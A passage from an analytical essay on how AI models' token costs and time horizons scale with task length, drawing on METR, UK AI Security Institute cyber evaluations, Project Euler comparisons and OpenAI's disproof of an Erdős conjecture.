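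A company saves less if it can't tell in advance which tasks a model will fail. Suppose it has a hundred equally long tasks at the model's 50% horizon. It tries the model once on each, at 3% of the human cost, and pays people to do the 50 that fail. The total is 53% of the cost of having people do all hundred, and nearly all of it is wages. Halving the price of tokens would only lower the total to 51.5%.

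This assumes that finding the failures costs nothing. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on issues from METR's own code, its maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to assess each attempt, and outside contractors took eight. Some of these issues take a maintainer only five minutes to fix, so checking the model's work could use up most of the saving. On an eight-hour task, 3.5 minutes would be less than 1% of the human cost, though longer solutions presumably take longer to check.

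The human cost in the ratio may also be too high. METR says its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the people it times know less about the task than someone who does similar work every day. If the 5- to 18-fold gap in speed between contractors and METR's own maintainers applied to the tasks in the reanalysis, and both earned the same hourly wage, a ratio of 3% would become 15% to 54%. If familiarity with the code saves a larger share of the time on longer tasks, the ratio for experienced staff could rise with task length even though the ratio for contractors does not.

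Differences between scaffolds are harder to correct for. METR ran most of the older models in a simple loop, but it ran o1 in the scaffold that rates several possible actions at each step and uses more tokens, which may partly explain o1's high ratio at the 80% horizon. The analyst argued that scaffolds would have to change costs manyfold to affect the overall trend. Scaffold differences could have hidden a steady rise only if newer models had also been run in progressively cheaper scaffolds.

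### Horizons under a price cap

The reanalysis also calculated an affordable time horizon, the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing for less than a chosen fraction of the human cost. This shows how much of a model's performance depends on its expensive runs, which a median ratio near the horizon doesn't.

This cap rises with the length of the task, unlike the spending limits on METR's charts. At the hourly wage that Kwa and colleagues use, a cap of 1/32 of human cost allows about 37 cents for a five-minute task, $4.49 for a one-hour task and $36 for an eight-hour task.

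The obvious method would be to count any run above the cap as a failure and fit METR's usual logistic curve. But that curve can only fall as tasks get longer (or only rise), and the two things that matter here move in opposite directions. Models solve fewer of the longer tasks, but the ones they do solve are more likely to fall under the cap. So the analyst fitted two logistic curves for each model and multiplied them:

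P(solved and affordable) = P(solved) × P(affordable, if solved)

Both probabilities depend on task length. Suppose a model solves 60% of two-hour tasks and 90% of its solutions are under the cap. The product is 54%, so two-hour tasks are within its affordable horizon. If it solves 52% of three-hour tasks and 92% of those solutions are under the cap, the product is 48%, so three-hour tasks are just beyond that horizon. The affordable horizon is therefore between two and three hours, while the ordinary 50% horizon is slightly over three hours.

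For models released since the start of 2024, the 50% horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no cost cap and with caps of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32 of human cost. At that rate, the horizon grows about 12-fold to 16-fold a year. The 80% horizon doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months. Tight caps excluded some models, so the trends under those caps rest on fewer data points. This matters less to a buyer, who can choose any model that is cheap enough, than to someone measuring how a particular line of models has improved.

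The analyst applied the caps only after the runs ended, so the capped results, like METR's charts, may understate what models can do on a small budget.

### What a flat ratio implies for b

The cost ratio grows as t^(b−1), so b is one if the ratio stays flat as tasks get longer and below one if it falls.

The trend across models is weak evidence for this, because each model has its own value of a, the number of tokens it needs for a one-hour task. Suppose b is 1.5 for every model. A new model with the same a as the old one but a horizon four times as long would have twice the ratio at its horizon. If the new model also needed half as many tokens for a one-hour task, the ratio would be unchanged. The trend across models would then be flat even though each model is more expensive relative to people on longer tasks.

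Comparing long and short tasks for the same model avoids this problem. The reanalysis did this for a selection of models, using only successful runs and leaving out tasks shorter than a minute and a half, most of which METR had run with a different scaffold. The cost ratio fell as tasks got longer, so b is about one or lower on solved tasks. If b were 1.5, the ratio would have been almost eight times as high for ten-hour tasks as for ten-minute ones.

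The analyst did not conclude that models are more efficient on longer tasks, because models solve few of these tasks and probably succeed on the ones that happen to be cheap. Across all long tasks, b could therefore be higher.

### Why it says little about α

The cost ratios leave out the tasks that the model failed, so a b of one would not by itself imply an α of one. It would if the model could solve every task given enough tokens.

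METR's survey defines human-relative cost as what a person must spend to reach a given score divided by what the agent must spend, the inverse of the cost ratio. According to the survey, this number is the same at every score if the agent's curve is the human curve shifted sideways on a logarithmic scale. When the score is task length, the agent's curve would then have a slope of one. But the condition has to hold at every score, and the agent has no finite cost for a score it can't reach.

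For example, suppose a model solves 70% of one-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 30% of four-hour tasks, always at 3% of human cost, and would fail the rest on any budget. Its cost ratio is the same at every task length, so b is one. But once the budget covers the tasks it can solve, its horizon stays at two hours however much more is spent, so α is zero. Spending ten times as much would not help, though a company that saw only the 3% figure might expect it to let the model do twenty-hour tasks.

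The affordable horizons suggest a low α, at least near the plateau. For Claude Opus 4, tightening the cap from 1/4 to 1/32 of human cost shortened the horizon only modestly. If α were 1/3 over that range, the eightfold tighter cap should shorten the horizon by a factor of about 2.8 (the square root of eight), and a higher α should shorten it more. Most of this model's horizon comes from tasks it solves cheaply, so loosening the cap would add little.

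According to the reanalysis, it isn't yet clear how much longer horizons could become with more spending, but any gain would add to the existing trend and so could only bring automation forward. Past the plateau, α depends on how many failures turn into successes when the same model gets more tokens, which can't be measured from successful runs.

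## Cyber tasks run at small and large budgets by the UK AI Security Institute

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, directly measured how many more tasks models solve with far larger budgets than usual. For cyber tasks it also estimated time horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens, which give an α about twice the 0.31 from METR's GPT-5 chart. A second AISI result, on the fewest tokens that any model needed for each task, should give b, but as published, it leaves some doubt about which variable the exponent belongs to.

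### The set-up

McFadyen and colleagues tested three generations of models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). The models attempted up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath, the software benchmarks SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench, and HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians.

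The researchers added earlier AISI results on two cyber benchmarks. Ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained security puzzles solved by finding a hidden string, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Five models had attempted The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The newest of these models dates from April 2026. Later models are considerably stronger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models completed a harder simulated network in every finished run.

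On the five main benchmarks, the model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and after each one a message invited it to refine the answer or try something different. In half of the runs, the model learned whether each answer was correct, and the run stopped at the first correct one. In the other half, it learned only that the system had saved its answer. Each model made five runs per task under each condition. The cyber runs used a similar set-up with feedback.

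As on METR's chart, a run counts as a success at a given budget only if it submitted a correct answer within that budget. But these models could submit answers during the run, so there was less benefit in delaying a correct answer until the budget ran out. The scoring is generous in the runs without feedback, because a correct answer counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or only the last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench.

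A stopping rule also affects how to read the curves. A run ended if the model submitted at least three answers in a row that a second model judged equivalent. Without feedback, 92% to 100% of runs ended this way on every main benchmark except TerminalBench, where about a third used up their tokens, so most runs never reached the stated budget. A flat curve may mean that the model had no new answers to try, or that the rule stopped it before it produced one.

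### Where more tokens raised the score

McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at their largest budgets with scores at the budgets typical of published evaluations. Where the typical budgets covered a range, they measured the gain from the top of that range.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
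| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

For the two largest gains, the spread between models was almost as big as the average gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models received feedback on whether their answers were correct and 8.3 points when they didn't.

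The gains on the two software benchmarks are small because typical budgets for them are already large, and most of the improvement from extra tokens comes at smaller budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on these benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

On HealthBench, though, all six models had levelled off by 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. McFadyen and colleagues also mention that answering the questions may depend mainly on what a model already knows, or that the automatic grader or the scaffold may have kept improvements from showing. Every HealthBench run without feedback ended because the model was repeating itself, so hardly anything was tested near 10 million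 tokens.

The cyber scores rose for longer. At 50 million tokens, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks, which the researchers defined as gaining at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. That threshold is low, but the gains were often much larger. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports an earlier test with the security company Irregular, found that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, traces this pattern to the curves of individual tasks.

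Some cyber tests show little gain from larger budgets. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) applied a range of token limits to completed runs by two unnamed models. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, one model regularly reached its token limit, but a much larger budget brought only a negligible improvement. On Intercode, another cyber benchmark, nearly all successes took less than 2.5 million tokens. Evidently, even when a cyber task has a clear success signal, a large budget is useful only if the model is good enough to make progress with it and the task is hard enough to need it.

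The large budgets cost little compared with an expert's wages for long tasks. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI's average run cost about $10 and its most expensive run cost less than $60. At the wage Kwa and colleagues used, eight hours of an expert's time costs about $1,150, so a $60 run would cost about 5% as much as paying an expert for an eight-hour task. For a ten-minute task, a $60 run would cost more than twice as much as the expert.

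AISI and Irregular also calculated the cost per success at each budget, which is the same idea as cost-of-pass. On difficult tasks, this cost fell at first as the budget grew, because very small budgets produced few or no successes. It rose again at larger budgets, because the extra tokens went to runs that were never going to succeed. The budget with the lowest cost per success resembles Ord's sweet spot, but this measure includes the money spent on failures, which his method doesn't.

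### The 80% horizon at two budgets

Calculating α from success rates requires knowing how long the tasks take humans. For its capture-the-flag tasks, AISI timed experts on just over a third and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses these times to calculate a model's 80% horizon, the human time for tasks on which the model succeeds 80% of the time. METR usually reports the 50% horizon instead. AISI usually limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results are comparable over time. With that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

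AISI later re-estimated the horizons with a budget of 50 million tokens. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, and the horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend across models was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

AISI doesn't convert these figures into an exponent, but the arithmetic is short. The budget grew by a factor of 20 and the horizons by factors of six and seven, so

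α = ln 6 / ln 20 ≈ 0.60 for the single model, and

α = ln 7 / ln 20 ≈ 0.65 at the frontier.

With an α of 0.60, ten times the tokens would let a model do tasks about four times as long, compared with twice as long under Ord's GPT-5 figures and ten times as long for the engineer. Each value of α is calculated from only two points, both rounded. If the single model's true horizons were between 35 and 45 minutes at the small budget and between 3.5 and 4.5 hours at the large one, α could be from 0.51 to 0.68. With only two points, we also can't tell whether the curve was bending between them.

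The frontier value is the less certain of the two. The longest task in AISI's cyber suite takes 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, solved all six on every attempt even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI had earlier said that without this limit, success rates were too high to calculate horizons. Fitting a logistic curve requires some failures on long tasks to locate the point where success drops to 80%.

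AISI dealt with this by using a penalised fit, which discourages extreme values when the data don't determine the curve, so the 14-hour figure depends partly on the penalty. α would be 0.54 if the true figure were 10 hours and 0.77 if it were 20 hours. It is also unclear whether the frontier figures describe the same model at both budgets or two points on trend lines fitted through several models. The single model's 4 hours is well inside the range of the tasks, so I'd put more weight on 0.60.

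Even that value may be too high, because AISI estimated the horizons from what it calls token-censored success rates. As with METR's chart, the model might have done better at 2.5 million tokens if it had planned for that budget. If the single model could have managed 80-minute tasks that way, its horizon would only have tripled and α would be 0.37, within the range that seemed compatible with METR's chart.

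An 80% horizon grows by the same factor as METR's 50% horizon only if the success curve keeps the same steepness. More tokens might also make success more consistent on tasks a model can already do, which would make the curve steeper and lengthen the 80% horizon faster than the 50% horizon. If the steepness, β, rose from 0.86 to 1.2 as the budget grew, a sixfold increase in the 80% horizon would correspond to a 3.8-fold increase in the 50% horizon, and α at 50% would be about 0.45. AISI hasn't published the steepness at each budget, so the size of this effect is unknown.

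Cyber measurements by Lyptus Research give a higher α. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the group estimated that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million, which gives an α of 0.76. However, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the work, reports that the 10.5-hour figure came from re-running only the tasks the model had failed. Even with no increase in budget, retrying failures would raise the success rate from 50% to 75% on tasks where each attempt independently has a 50% chance. The 0.76 therefore includes the benefit of another attempt as well as that of a larger budget, and the true α is probably lower.

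### The fewest tokens a task needs

AISI also plotted the fewest tokens any model used to complete each task against the time a person needs to complete it. The comparison covered 211 METR software tasks, with runs from 20 models, and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks, with runs from 11 models.

Even the lowest token counts were higher for longer tasks, which AISI takes as a sign that the work itself requires the tokens. The data points are widely scattered, but AISI fitted a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0 across both suites.

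The comparison with people depends on which variable has the exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. If tokens grow as human time to that power, b is between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes people ten times as long would then need five to ten times the tokens, so models would scale at least as well as people. If human time grows as tokens to that power, b is between 1.0 and 1.43. The longer task would then need 10 to 27 times the tokens, and models would at best keep pace with people.

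The first interpretation is the natural one. AISI plots tokens against human time and writes that the compute an agent needs grows in proportion to that time, which would mean b = 1. But its examples of the power law, taken literally, imply a higher b. It says a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and week-long work billions. Going from a minute to an hour multiplies human time by 60 and tokens by 1,000, so b = ln 1,000 / ln 60 ≈ 1.69. Going from an hour to a 40-hour week gives b ≈ 1.87.

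The table compares this illustration with the possible values of b, assuming that a one-minute task needs 5,000 tokens.

| b | One minute | One hour | 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5,000 | 88,000 | 1.2 million |
| 1.0 | 5,000 | 300,000 | 12 million |
| 1.43 | 5,000 | 1.7 million | 340 million |
| AISI's illustration | thousands | millions | billions |

Neither interpretation predicts billions of tokens for a week-long task, although a b of 1.43 comes much closer. AISI's wording is loose, so the 5,000 figure could be wrong by a large factor. But if b were one and an hour-long task needed a million tokens, a one-minute task would need about 17,000 and a week-long task only 40 million. AISI probably extrapolated the figure for a week, since its own tasks only go up to 12 hours.

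AISI's technical paper (McFadyen et al.) doesn't resolve this, because it reports neither the power law nor the horizons. AISI describes the power law as forthcoming work. Until that work is published, 0.7 to 1.0 is best treated as a probable range for b that conflicts with AISI's own example.

Part of the steep growth in the example could come from how total tokens are counted. Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens at each step and rereads everything so far. After 65 steps, the text is 130,000 tokens long and the agent has used about 4.3 million tokens in total. At that length, the set-up of McFadyen and colleagues replaces earlier steps with a summary. Up to that point, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total. After it, every further 65 steps or so adds roughly the same number of tokens again. If the number of steps grows in line with human time, b would be close to two on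 short tasks and close to one on long ones. This could explain a jump from thousands to millions of tokens between a minute and an hour, but not another thousandfold jump between an hour and a week.

The scatter in the data adds to the doubt about direction. If the points lay exactly on a line, swapping the axes would turn a slope of 0.7 into 1/0.7 = 1.43. With scattered points, an ordinary least-squares fit gives a shallower slope whichever variable it predicts, and the product of the two slopes is r², the share of the variation that the line explains. If r² were 0.5, a slope of 0.7 for tokens against time would imply a slope of 0.71 for time against tokens. The same data could therefore produce an exponent of about 0.7 in either direction, so inverting AISI's figure to get an α of 1.43 is not justified.

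Using the minimum also affects the slope. Models solve short tasks many times, so the lowest token count among those successes is likely to be unusually low, while a long task may have only one or two successes. The minimum therefore rises faster with task length than typical token use does. Other effects work in the opposite direction. Tasks that need more tokens than the budget allows never appear in the data, and most of them are probably long. Newer models, which solve more of the long tasks, also used fewer output tokens on four of the six benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, so long tasks may appear to need fewer tokens than they would for any one model.

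In the idealised case where α = 1/b, the cyber horizons would imply a b of about 1.5 to 1.7, above both interpretations of AISI's power law. The two results can still be compatible, because an 80% horizon requires one model to succeed on four out of five attempts, while the minimum requires only one success by any model. If the minimum grows in proportion to human time, but reliable success takes an increasing multiple of that minimum on longer tasks, b could be 1 for the minimums while α is only 0.60.

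## Project Euler: a mathematician's conjecture that machines scale worse than people

At a workshop in September 2025, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that AI systems scale worse than people at finding proofs. A machine may be much faster on short proofs, but if its search time grows faster with proof length than a person's does, people will eventually overtake it. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, turned this into a prediction that the cost exponent b is above one. They tested it on Project Euler, an online collection of problems that combine mathematics and programming. For most models, b was below one, though only on problems they could already solve fairly reliably.

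### Pruning the search

Gowers compared f(n), the time a trained research mathematician can expect to spend finding a "nice" proof of length n, with g(n), the same quantity for a system built by current training methods. He hypothesized that g grows much faster than f. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) recounts that Kurt Gödel had earlier asked John von Neumann how fast a machine's running time must grow with n to decide whether a statement has a proof of length n.

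The growth can be very fast because every step of a proof offers several choices. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) roughly estimates the search time as the number of choices per step raised to the number of steps, so doubling the steps squares the time. Dropping unpromising branches reduces the choices but may discard a correct argument and leave only longer ones. Gowers thinks people are unusually good at this pruning. He and Mohan Ganesalingam had written in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (2013) that human techniques reach deep into the space of proofs but can find only a tiny fraction of what is there.

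Holmes and Schmitt's toy model treats a proof as a string of N symbols from an alphabet of size A. A naive search checks about A^N strings. Pruning shortens the effective length from N to pN, where a smaller p means better pruning. A person then needs about A^(p_human × N) checks and a machine about A^(p_machine × N). The second number is the first raised to the power p_machine / p_human, so

t_machine = a × t_human^b, where b = p_machine / p_human.

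The machine's speed affects only a. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the alphabet has ten symbols, p is 0.02 for the person and 0.03 for the machine, and the person makes one check per second while the machine makes a thousand. Then b is 1.5.

| Proof length | Person's time | Machine's time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 seconds | 1 second |
| 200 | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| 300 | 12 days | 12 days |
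| 400 | 3 years | 32 years |

Polynomial growth can also give a fixed b. If people's time grew as n² and the machine's as n³, b would be 1.5. But if people's time grew in proportion to the length of the proof while the machine's grew exponentially, the log-log plot would curve upwards and b would keep rising. Gowers's proposal doesn't specify how either time grows. Holmes and Schmitt offer the toy model only as motivation, since the answer to a Project Euler problem is a number, not a proof.

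Gowers later suggested, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), that the difficulty of a proof is roughly 2^k + t, where k is the length in bits of the hints an expert would need and t is the time the expert would take to finish the proof with them. An expert without the hints could try all 2^k possible strings of k bits. Gowers could see people keeping an advantage for another two years only if AI explored possible hints much less efficiently than people do, and he saw no obvious sign of this in the reasoning of the OpenAI model he was discussing.

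Three months later, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) seemed slightly more inclined to think that people prune better. GPT-5.6 Pro often offered him approaches that seemed promising until he thought about them carefully. He suggested that models may succeed with very inefficient methods, and that their speed and knowledge have so far hidden the combinatorial explosion. He was writing about the models of early August 2026 and expected them to keep improving quickly. In the toy model, a small a would similarly hide an exponent b above one, because the machine would win on every problem tried so far. Fitting the exponent could still reveal this, since the machine's lead would already be shrinking on the harder problems.

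### Fifty problems and the five fastest solvers

Project Euler publishes new problems on a schedule and records how long after publication each user submits a correct answer. Holmes and Schmitt used 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026. Because some users start hours or days late, Holmes and Schmitt took the geometric mean of the five fastest times for each problem, assuming that those people started almost immediately. The typical problem took these solvers about 26 minutes.

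The AI results come from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent mathematics problems. They cover 3,840 attempts by 26 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, sometimes inside a scaffold. Holmes and Schmitt left out one configuration because it had attempted only the seven problems the other models failed to solve.

They measured the machine's effort on each problem as

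tokens generated in all attempts / number of correct attempts.

This is the same idea as cost-of-pass, but in tokens instead of money. Counting only successful attempts would reward a model that guesses a strategy early, finishes quickly when the guess is right and wastes tokens when it is wrong. Including failed attempts matters because the median failed attempt used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median successful one. Unlike AISI's totals, the count excludes text that a model rereads, which removes one reason b might look high.

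This measure becomes erratic when a model rarely succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in twenty attempts, its value depends on one lucky run. Holmes and Schmitt therefore dropped any problem that a model solved in fewer than half of its attempts, then fitted the power law separately for each model.

### Exponents below one

In 20 of the 25 configurations, b was below one. These are the results for the three strongest configurations, including the exponents Holmes and Schmitt got when they moved the filter to a 25% or 75% success rate.

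| Model | b | 90% interval | b with 25% filter | b with 75% filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.644 | 0.49 to 0.80 | 0.752 | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.722 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.773 | 0.674 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 0.36 to 0.60 | 0.547 | 0.425 |

GPT-5.4 uses only about 4.4 times as many tokens on a problem that takes people ten times as long. On the fitted line, it generates about 18,000 tokens per correct answer on a ten-minute problem and 59,000 on a one-hour problem. For GPT-5.2, b was 0.813, with an interval that extends just above one. The intervals come from refitting the line to random resamples of the problems, so they don't account for errors in the human times. They also depend on the choice to predict tokens from human time. With points this scattered, predicting human time from tokens would give a different b.

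The five exponents above one all belong to models in scaffolds that break the problem into parts, retry or check answers. All eight scaffolded configurations had a higher b than the plain version of the same model. For example, Grok 4 went from 0.44 to 1.53, and GPT-5 went from 0.40 to 0.93 in one scaffold and 1.60 in another, though the last figure is based on only four problems. Holmes and Schmitt suggest that scaffolds make more of the search visible in the token count. Scaffolds may also bring harder problems into the fit. GPT-5's 50% horizon on Project Euler rose from 34 to 86 minutes in the first scaffold, so the fit could include problems that the filter would have removed for the plain model. The comparison is rough because the scaffolded and plain versions attempted different problems and made different numbers of attempts.

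The data still don't support the conjecture when the human baseline changes. GPT-5.4's b is 0.669 when the baseline is the fastest solver alone and 0.472 when it is the fastest 50. Its 50% horizon depends far more on the baseline, rising from 2.7 hours to 107 hours with the same change. Some of the fastest people may have used AI, which would make the human times too short, but nobody knows on which problems.

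The contest also had different rules for people and models. People race to be first and can submit answers until the site accepts one. The plain models could run code up to 200 times but gave only one answer, and they weren't rewarded for finishing quickly.

Psychologists' data on shorter reasoning tasks can't determine the exponent either. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites earlier work in which the length of models' reasoning tracked human response times on seven kinds of task, with correlations from 0.34 to 0.89. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) looks for the same relationship with both quantities on logarithmic scales, adjusting for question length. A high correlation means that the points lie close to a line, but the line's slope, which on logarithmic scales is the exponent, could be 0.5 or 2.

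### What the filter leaves out

In the table above, b rises for all three models as the filter includes harder problems. It stays below one at every setting, so the 50% threshold didn't create the result. But no setting can include problems that a model never solves, because their cost per correct answer is infinite. An exponent of 0.644 means that GPT-5.4 gets cheaper relative to people as problems get harder, until it starts failing most attempts.

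A problem with a 1% success rate takes a hundred attempts on average to solve, but the filter keeps only problems that take an average of two or fewer. How fast the number of attempts grows on the excluded problems depends on how success declines with difficulty, which Holmes and Schmitt also studied.

### A constant rate of failure

The simplest assumption is that a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, where the minutes are human working time. Ord proposed this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) to explain METR's results. The chance of success is then

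p = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the half-life, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the probability, so a model that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks succeeds on 81% of two-hour tasks. Ord thought a good fit would suggest that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

To test this, Holmes and Schmitt sorted the problems by human time into six equal groups and fitted a line to the logarithm of the success rate, fixing success at 100% for a human time of zero. The median R² over 22 configurations was 0.92. GPT-5.4 had an R² of 0.994 and a half-life of 4.1 hours, while GPT-5.1's R² was only 0.47. Each line was fitted to at most six points, and groups without a single success had to be left out because zero has no logarithm. Leaving them out makes the fit look better than it should for any model whose success rate falls to zero on the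 hardest problems.

The 80% horizons also test whether the failure rate is constant. A constant rate would make the 80% horizon 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon (log 0.5 / log 0.8). On METR's tasks, Kwa and colleagues found a gap of four to six times, so success falls more gradually than a constant rate implies. On Project Euler, the gap is 3.2 times for GPT-5.4 but between 1.6 and 2.7 for every other model with a published horizon. For most models, success on Project Euler therefore seems to fall more abruptly than a constant rate implies, though these horizons come from logistic curves and the test is approximate.

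Experiments that lengthen the same kind of task test the idea more cleanly than a mixture of unrelated problems does. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that success declined geometrically with task length across 10,664 runs. The decline was steepest on a cipher task, in which one wrong early edit spoils every later step. Project Euler is less suited to the idea, as Holmes and Schmitt acknowledge, because solving a problem often depends on finding one mathematical reduction, after which little can go wrong.

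Ord no longer assumes a constant failure rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his newer view that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". This view draws on fits of the more general curve p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ), where the failure rate is constant if κ is one and falls over time if κ is lower. The same paper reports that Hamilton (2026) put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for state-of-the-art models and near 0.37 for people.

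But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* also explains why such fits can mislead. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of work on half of the tasks and a 30% chance on the other half. It succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks (the average of 81% and 9%). A single constant failure rate would give 36% for two-hour tasks, so the failure rate appears to fall with time, although it is constant within every task.

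The constant-rate model also predicts how much a larger token budget helps. If an early mistake is fatal, continuing the run is useless and the extra tokens should go to new attempts. The table applies this to an AI model with a half-life of four hours, close to GPT-5.4's. It assumes that attempts are independent, that they use the same number of tokens at every task length and that a checker can identify the right answer, as the Project Euler site can.

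| Attempts | Longest task with a 50% chance of at least one success | α over the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | |
| 10 | 16 hours | 0.59 |
| 100 | 29 hours | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 42 hours | 0.17 |

After the first step, each tenfold increase in tokens adds about 13 hours to the horizon instead of multiplying it. A model could therefore have a b of 0.64 on problems it already solves and an α far below one when its budget has to cover harder ones. A falling failure rate would raise α. With a κ of 0.6, every α in the table is divided by 0.6, so the first tenfold increase would give 0.99, almost the human slope, but the third would still give only 0.28. The need for longer attempts on longer tasks would lower α, as would a model's tendency to fail repeatedly on the same problem, which GPT-5 showed on METR's tasks.

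### Why b might be low

Holmes and Schmitt offer five explanations, which they call speculative, for how models could scale this well and still fail on the hardest problems.

One explanation is that Project Euler mixes mathematical thinking with programming, and models are much faster at the programming. In one example, a person thinks for 30 minutes and programs for two hours, while a model thinks for 45 minutes and programs for 15. The model is slower at the mathematics but finishes in one hour, compared with two and a half for the person. Faster programming lowers b only if programming takes up a growing share of people's time on harder problems. If the share is constant, it lowers a and leaves b unchanged. Models can also test candidate approaches in code instead of thinking them through.

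Models can also draw on more standard techniques than any one person can. Most Project Euler problems reduce to one of these techniques, so a model only has to identify the right one, while a person who doesn't know it may have to improvise. Research often requires new definitions and theories, and Holmes and Schmitt saw no clear evidence that models could compete with people at creating them.

The low exponent might instead come from waste on easy problems. Reasoning models tend to overthink simple questions, rechecking answers and trying alternative methods for little benefit. Suppose a model needs 100,000 tokens per hour of human time, so that b is one, but adds 20,000 tokens of checking to every problem. It uses 30,000 tokens on a six-minute problem, 120,000 on a one-hour problem and just over a million on a ten-hour problem. The slope is 0.60 between the first two and 0.93 between the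 last two. Since most of the problems in the data took people well under an hour, an overhead of this size could produce something close to GPT-5.4's exponent even if the model had no advantage in the mathematics itself. But most studies of overthinking use far easier questions, so the size of the overhead on Project Euler is unknown. Running the models again with instructions to answer quickly would help measure it.

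The remaining explanations concern the models' failures on hard problems. Small errors and dead ends may accumulate over a long chain of reasoning, and a model may drift from the original question as its own text comes to outweigh it. The scaffolds may also be inadequate. A researcher returns to half-finished arguments for months and develops an intuition for the problem, but the models had no comparable memory. Either explanation would limit how hard a problem a model can solve, but would not increase the compute it needs for the problems it does solve.

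### Problems that people had not solved

Holmes and Schmitt also wanted to explain why AI had not visibly accelerated mathematical research, but that was already changing. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős posed the problem in 1946 and believed the number grows barely faster than n. The model found arrangements in which the number of such pairs grows faster than Erdős believed possible.

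After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of inference compute. Even with the largest token budget, the internal model succeeded only about half the time, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*. These results can't be used to estimate α or b, because both require human solution times and no person had solved the problem. OpenAI also took the measurements on a problem it already knew the model could solve.

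The episode does bear on Gowers's idea about pruning. Shortly after the announcement, a mathematician found that GPT-5.5, a generally available model, could also disprove the conjecture if he gave it a small hint. By Gowers's measure, a ten-bit hint saves a search through about a thousand possibilities, so much of the difficulty may have been in choosing a direction. Good pruning keeps a search short, but here people had pruned the branch that contained the answer. Most of them believed Erdős and tried to prove the conjecture. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the contributors to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, had briefly looked for a counterexample and had thought of using number fields of increasing degree, as the model's proof does. He found the idea intimidating because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail.

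We also can't learn much about cost from single successes when nobody reports the failures. Daniel Litt, another contributor, notes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. OpenAI found the Erdős result while testing its model on a collection of such problems. When it announced solutions to ten more open problems that summer, it put the cost at under $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. If it had tried a hundred problems to solve those ten, each solution would have cost up to $20,000 by Holmes and Schmitt's method, which includes the cost of failed attempts.

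## The NanoGPT contest and other open-ended optimisation: where the human curve is measured

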